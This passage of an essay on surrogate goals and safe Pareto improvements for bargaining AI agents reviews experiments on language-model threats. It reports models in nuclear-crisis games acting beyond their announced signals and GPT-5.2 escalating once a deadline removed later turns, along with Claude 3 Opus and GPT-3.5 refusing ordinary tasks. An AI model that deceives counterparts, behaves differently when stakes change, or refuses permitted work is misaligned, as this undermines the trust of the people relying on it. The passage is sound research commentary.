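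Baumann calls the property Bob needs here "threatener-neutrality". *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) explains why it is hard to achieve when threateners know better than their targets how much a threatener would lose, for instance in reputation, by carrying out a threat. Suppose some threateners would lose 4 by running the campaign and others would lose 16, and Bob can't tell them apart. If he chooses a surrogate threat that any threatener would lose 10 by carrying out, the first group will keep threatening the campaign, while the second will have a threat that they would lose less by carrying out than before. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* treats private information as one of two main obstacles.

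A surrogate goal also can't deflect a warning, because Alice then wants to run the campaign for its own sake and has no use for a substitute.

A surrogate goal also doesn't help if the threatener committed herself to the campaign before learning about it. But she has less reason to avoid learning about a surrogate goal than about a refusal policy, because a properly designed surrogate goal doesn't reduce what she can expect to gain.

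### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change that benefits everyone no matter how they would otherwise have bargained. The parties can therefore accept such a change even if they disagree about who would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which the second driver has an extra option, to concede. Conceding gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would always do better by swerving, so we can leave conceding out when predicting how they will play. The remaining outcomes are in the middle column, with the first driver's payoff first:

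| Choices | Original game | Replacement game |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 3 on average. But if each expects the other to swerve anyway, both will reject the coin toss because they expect to get 5.

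In the replacement game, each driver writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both bind themselves to produce the payoffs in the right-hand column. If the first writes "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays him 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve, which gives each an average payoff of −2.

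Every payoff in the replacement game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This doesn't change which choice is best for a driver, whatever they expect the other to do, so neither has a reason to play differently. No outcome is worse for either driver, so both can accept the new game even if each still expects to win.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players burn money or sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the game's result. In randomly generated games, these options, and especially payments between players, made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and more valuable than earlier methods did.

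Another approach changes what happens after bargaining fails. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni and Clifton study programs that renegotiate when their demands would lead to a wasteful outcome. For example, one AI might demand half of a resource while another demands 80 percent and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Both could keep their demands but agree that, if they clash, they will fight without the device. They might also agree to simulate the war and accept the result.

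Under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each prefers to use a program like this. In the version DiGiovanni and Clifton study, no agent ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. But as with Yudkowsky's method, each must be able to verify that expecting to renegotiate didn't lead the other to demand more.

### The temptation to become tougher

Bob faces the same temptation once he has a surrogate goal. When Alice threatens to burn money, every refusal leaves him with 60, so he would like his agent never to give in. But if she foresees this, she will go back to threatening the campaign, and his tougher agent will leave him worse off. If it gives in half the time instead of 80 percent, his average under that threat falls from −8 to −20.

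Bob might end up with a tougher agent without intending to cheat. He might choose one because he feels safer, or firms with tougher agents might prosper and others might copy them. Alice would then need to know how tough his agent would have been if surrogate goals did not exist, and she may not be able to learn this from its code.

The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when insured against them. It considers two standards that Bob's agent might have to meet. "Participation independence" requires the agent to be as tough with a threatener who uses the surrogate as with one who doesn't. "Foreknowledge independence" also requires it to be as tough as it would have been if Bob had known from the start that Alice would not use the surrogate.

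Suppose Bob's agent gives in to everyone half the time, but Bob would have chosen one that gave in 80 percent of the time if he had expected Alice to keep threatening the campaign. His agent meets the first standard but not the second. The first is enough for DiGiovanni and Clifton's result, because Alice loses nothing by taking part. Meeting the second would also keep Bob from being too tough with threateners who never switch. Researchers disagree about whether the second standard is necessary.

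Bob might solve this by giving the agent its surrogate goal first and then letting it make every later bargaining decision. The agent would care about burned money when deciding how tough to be, so it would have no reason to become tougher. Alice might then need to verify only the agent's goals. This seems more practical for a single dispute than for a company that spends years choosing and training its agents, because the company can make them tougher long before any dispute begins.

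Adopting the goal early could also conflict with other safety rules. A developer might reasonably forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that this rule would stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human could approve it. The Center suggests an exception for that case, but the developer would have to make sure the AI could not use it to adopt other goals.

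Even if nobody cheats, a surrogate goal may not be Bob's best option. It can improve on his default strategy without being better than every other strategy. Oesterheld raised this problem, which the agenda describes as a gap in the justification. With an agent that gives in 80 percent of the time, the surrogate goal raises Bob's average from −8 to 12. Always refusing would give him 60 if it deterred Alice and −40 if it didn't, so it would be better than the surrogate goal if it had more than a 52 percent chance of deterring her.

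The parties may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use, since one improvement may favour Alice and another Bob. This brings back some of the original bargaining problem, although DiGiovanni and Clifton's result partly solves it.

### Teaching language models a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether agents based on language models could treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens instead to burn the amount of money that spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

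In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore threats that would not harm the user and to give in to highly effective ones, so the experiment can't show how often the models would give in without such instructions.

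The researchers compared three main methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further on examples) to respond to surrogate threats as models had responded to the ordinary versions of those threats.

The third method split the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation:

1. The model decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money.
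2. If it does, the model rewrites the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. The model responds to the rewritten scenario without seeing the original.

The separation matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its input shows that the threat is harmless. If the first two steps work perfectly, the model in the last step cannot treat surrogate threats differently from other threats.

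To measure how well each method worked, the researchers compared the chance that a model gave in to the surrogate threat with the chance that the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary threat. They squared the difference in each scenario and averaged the results. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

The researchers sampled only 20 responses to each threat, so chance alone could make identical behaviour look different. If a model gave in to both threats exactly half the time, the squared difference between its rates of giving in across two samples of 20 would average 0.025, equivalent to a difference of about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this sampling error, so some of their estimates were below zero.

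| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when money might burn but nobody made a threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple prompt** | Much worse than the others | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| **Fine-tuning** | Best | About 9 points |
| **Three steps** | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The last column comes from 1,216 scenarios that tested whether the surrogate goal affected behaviour where it shouldn't. For example, an agent that wants to prevent money from being burned might waste its owner's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The three-step method avoids most of these side effects because the model handles a situation normally unless it detects a surrogate threat.

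The simple prompt also lowered some models' scores on general tests of ability. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores did not fall. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall. With GPT-3.5, however, only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced valid results, because the model often refused to rewrite the threat.

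The paper appeared in April 2026, two years after the researchers fine-tuned these models, and by then others were already testing GPT-5.2. Newer models may follow the simple prompt better, so the advantage of the more complicated methods may have shrunk. The reason for separating the steps still applies, because a more capable model could also be better at noticing that a surrogate threat is harmless.

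The experiment tested whether an agent would give in equally often to both threats, which were designed to cost the threatener the same. It did not test whether a threatener would believe that the agent gives in equally often and switch to the surrogate threat. Even a small difference could keep a threatener from switching. If Alice knew the agent gave in to the surrogate threat 77 percent of the time and to the campaign threat 80 percent of the time, she would have no reason to switch, because the surrogate threat would cost her just as much.

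The agents could also only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues note that real targets have more options. Bob's agent might answer a hostile campaign with its own advertisements, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A real campaign might also draw in a third firm, which burning money would not do.

### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models threaten each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself.

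On each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. It then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Neither model saw the other's signal or action until both had chosen.

Payne's appendix counts 285 explicit conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, I will do that". It also reports how opponents responded to nuclear actions, which ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to using them:

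| What one side did | Cases | Opponent de-escalated next |
|---|---:|---:|
| Made an explicit conditional threat | 285 | 27% |
| Took any nuclear-level action | 268 | 25% |
| Used nuclear weapons | 28 | 14% |

The main text gives 18 percent for the last row. Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. But the 73 percent of conditional threats he counts as failures include cases where the opponent continued at the same level without escalating.

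De-escalation is a flawed measure of deterrence because an opponent can comply with a deterrent threat without de-escalating. GPT-5.2, for example, once threatened to respond if its opponent advanced further or used nuclear weapons. The opponent could have complied with the first part of that demand by keeping its forces where they were. When a threat demands withdrawal, a small reduction in violence might count as success even if the opponent keeps all the territory. The figures also don't show how often opponents would have de-escalated without a threat, so we can't use them to determine whether threats made de-escalation more or less likely.

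No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The closest any model came to conceding was returning its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to concede, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputations.

The rules offer a simpler explanation. On every turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A model therefore lost territory if it backed down and its opponent didn't, and a large enough loss ended the game. The models didn't see the numerical values of their actions, but they could see the territory change. Several scenarios also included a warning that backing down would lead allies to defect or rivals to attack.

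A target in this game had little assurance that complying would make it safe, because its opponent could promise to stop and then gain more territory by continuing. Claude, for example, usually did what it had signaled at low levels of escalation, but 70 percent of its middle-level actions and 60 percent of its high-level ones went further than it had announced.

### Was it compellence?

*Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's article about the study, describes the nuclear weapons as instruments of "compellence (taking territory)" rather than deterrence. In Schelling's terms, taking territory is brute force, not compellence. Payne's rules moved territory automatically, so a model could gain it by escalating even if its opponent never gave in.

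The models could still try to coerce each other, because a threat made on one turn could influence the opponent on the next. But they had no way to bind themselves to their signals. Their actions matched their signals about 70 percent of the time on average, and only half the time for Gemini. Their threats were closer to Alice's bare words than to a threat backed by a deposit, and in theory there is little reason to expect such threats to work well.

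The models also had little reason to stop making threats that failed. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats, often without following through. A model that abandoned a threat might lose credibility, but it didn't have to carry out the punishment.

The scoring also favoured using nuclear weapons over threatening to use them. A threat to attack cities counted for no more than a lesser nuclear threat until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne observes that the few successful deterrent threats came from models that had already shown they would act. This fits Schelling's account of credibility, but a game that rewards action more than threats is a poor test of how well a binding threat would work.

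The results are more informative about how much a model's behaviour can depend on its situation. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in its four open-ended games against other models, and it lost all of them. It won six of its eight games with a fixed deadline. In those games, the median of its highest escalation level in each game rose from deploying battlefield nuclear weapons to a point between threatening to attack cities and preparing to do so.

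As the deadline approached, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it had no later turn in which to recover. Its earlier restraint had led its opponents to predict more restraint, and some did so again just before it attacked. The deadline games had different stories and stakes from the other games, so Payne can't attribute the whole change in GPT-5.2's behavior to the deadline. He ran only 21 games, and he expected newer models to replace the three he tested soon.

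This kind of change would also make a surrogate goal harder to trust. Alice might test Bob's agent in a hundred small disputes and find that it gave in equally often to both kinds of threat. But if the agent could behave differently when Bob was about to lose his whole business, those tests would not give her enough reason to stop threatening the campaign.
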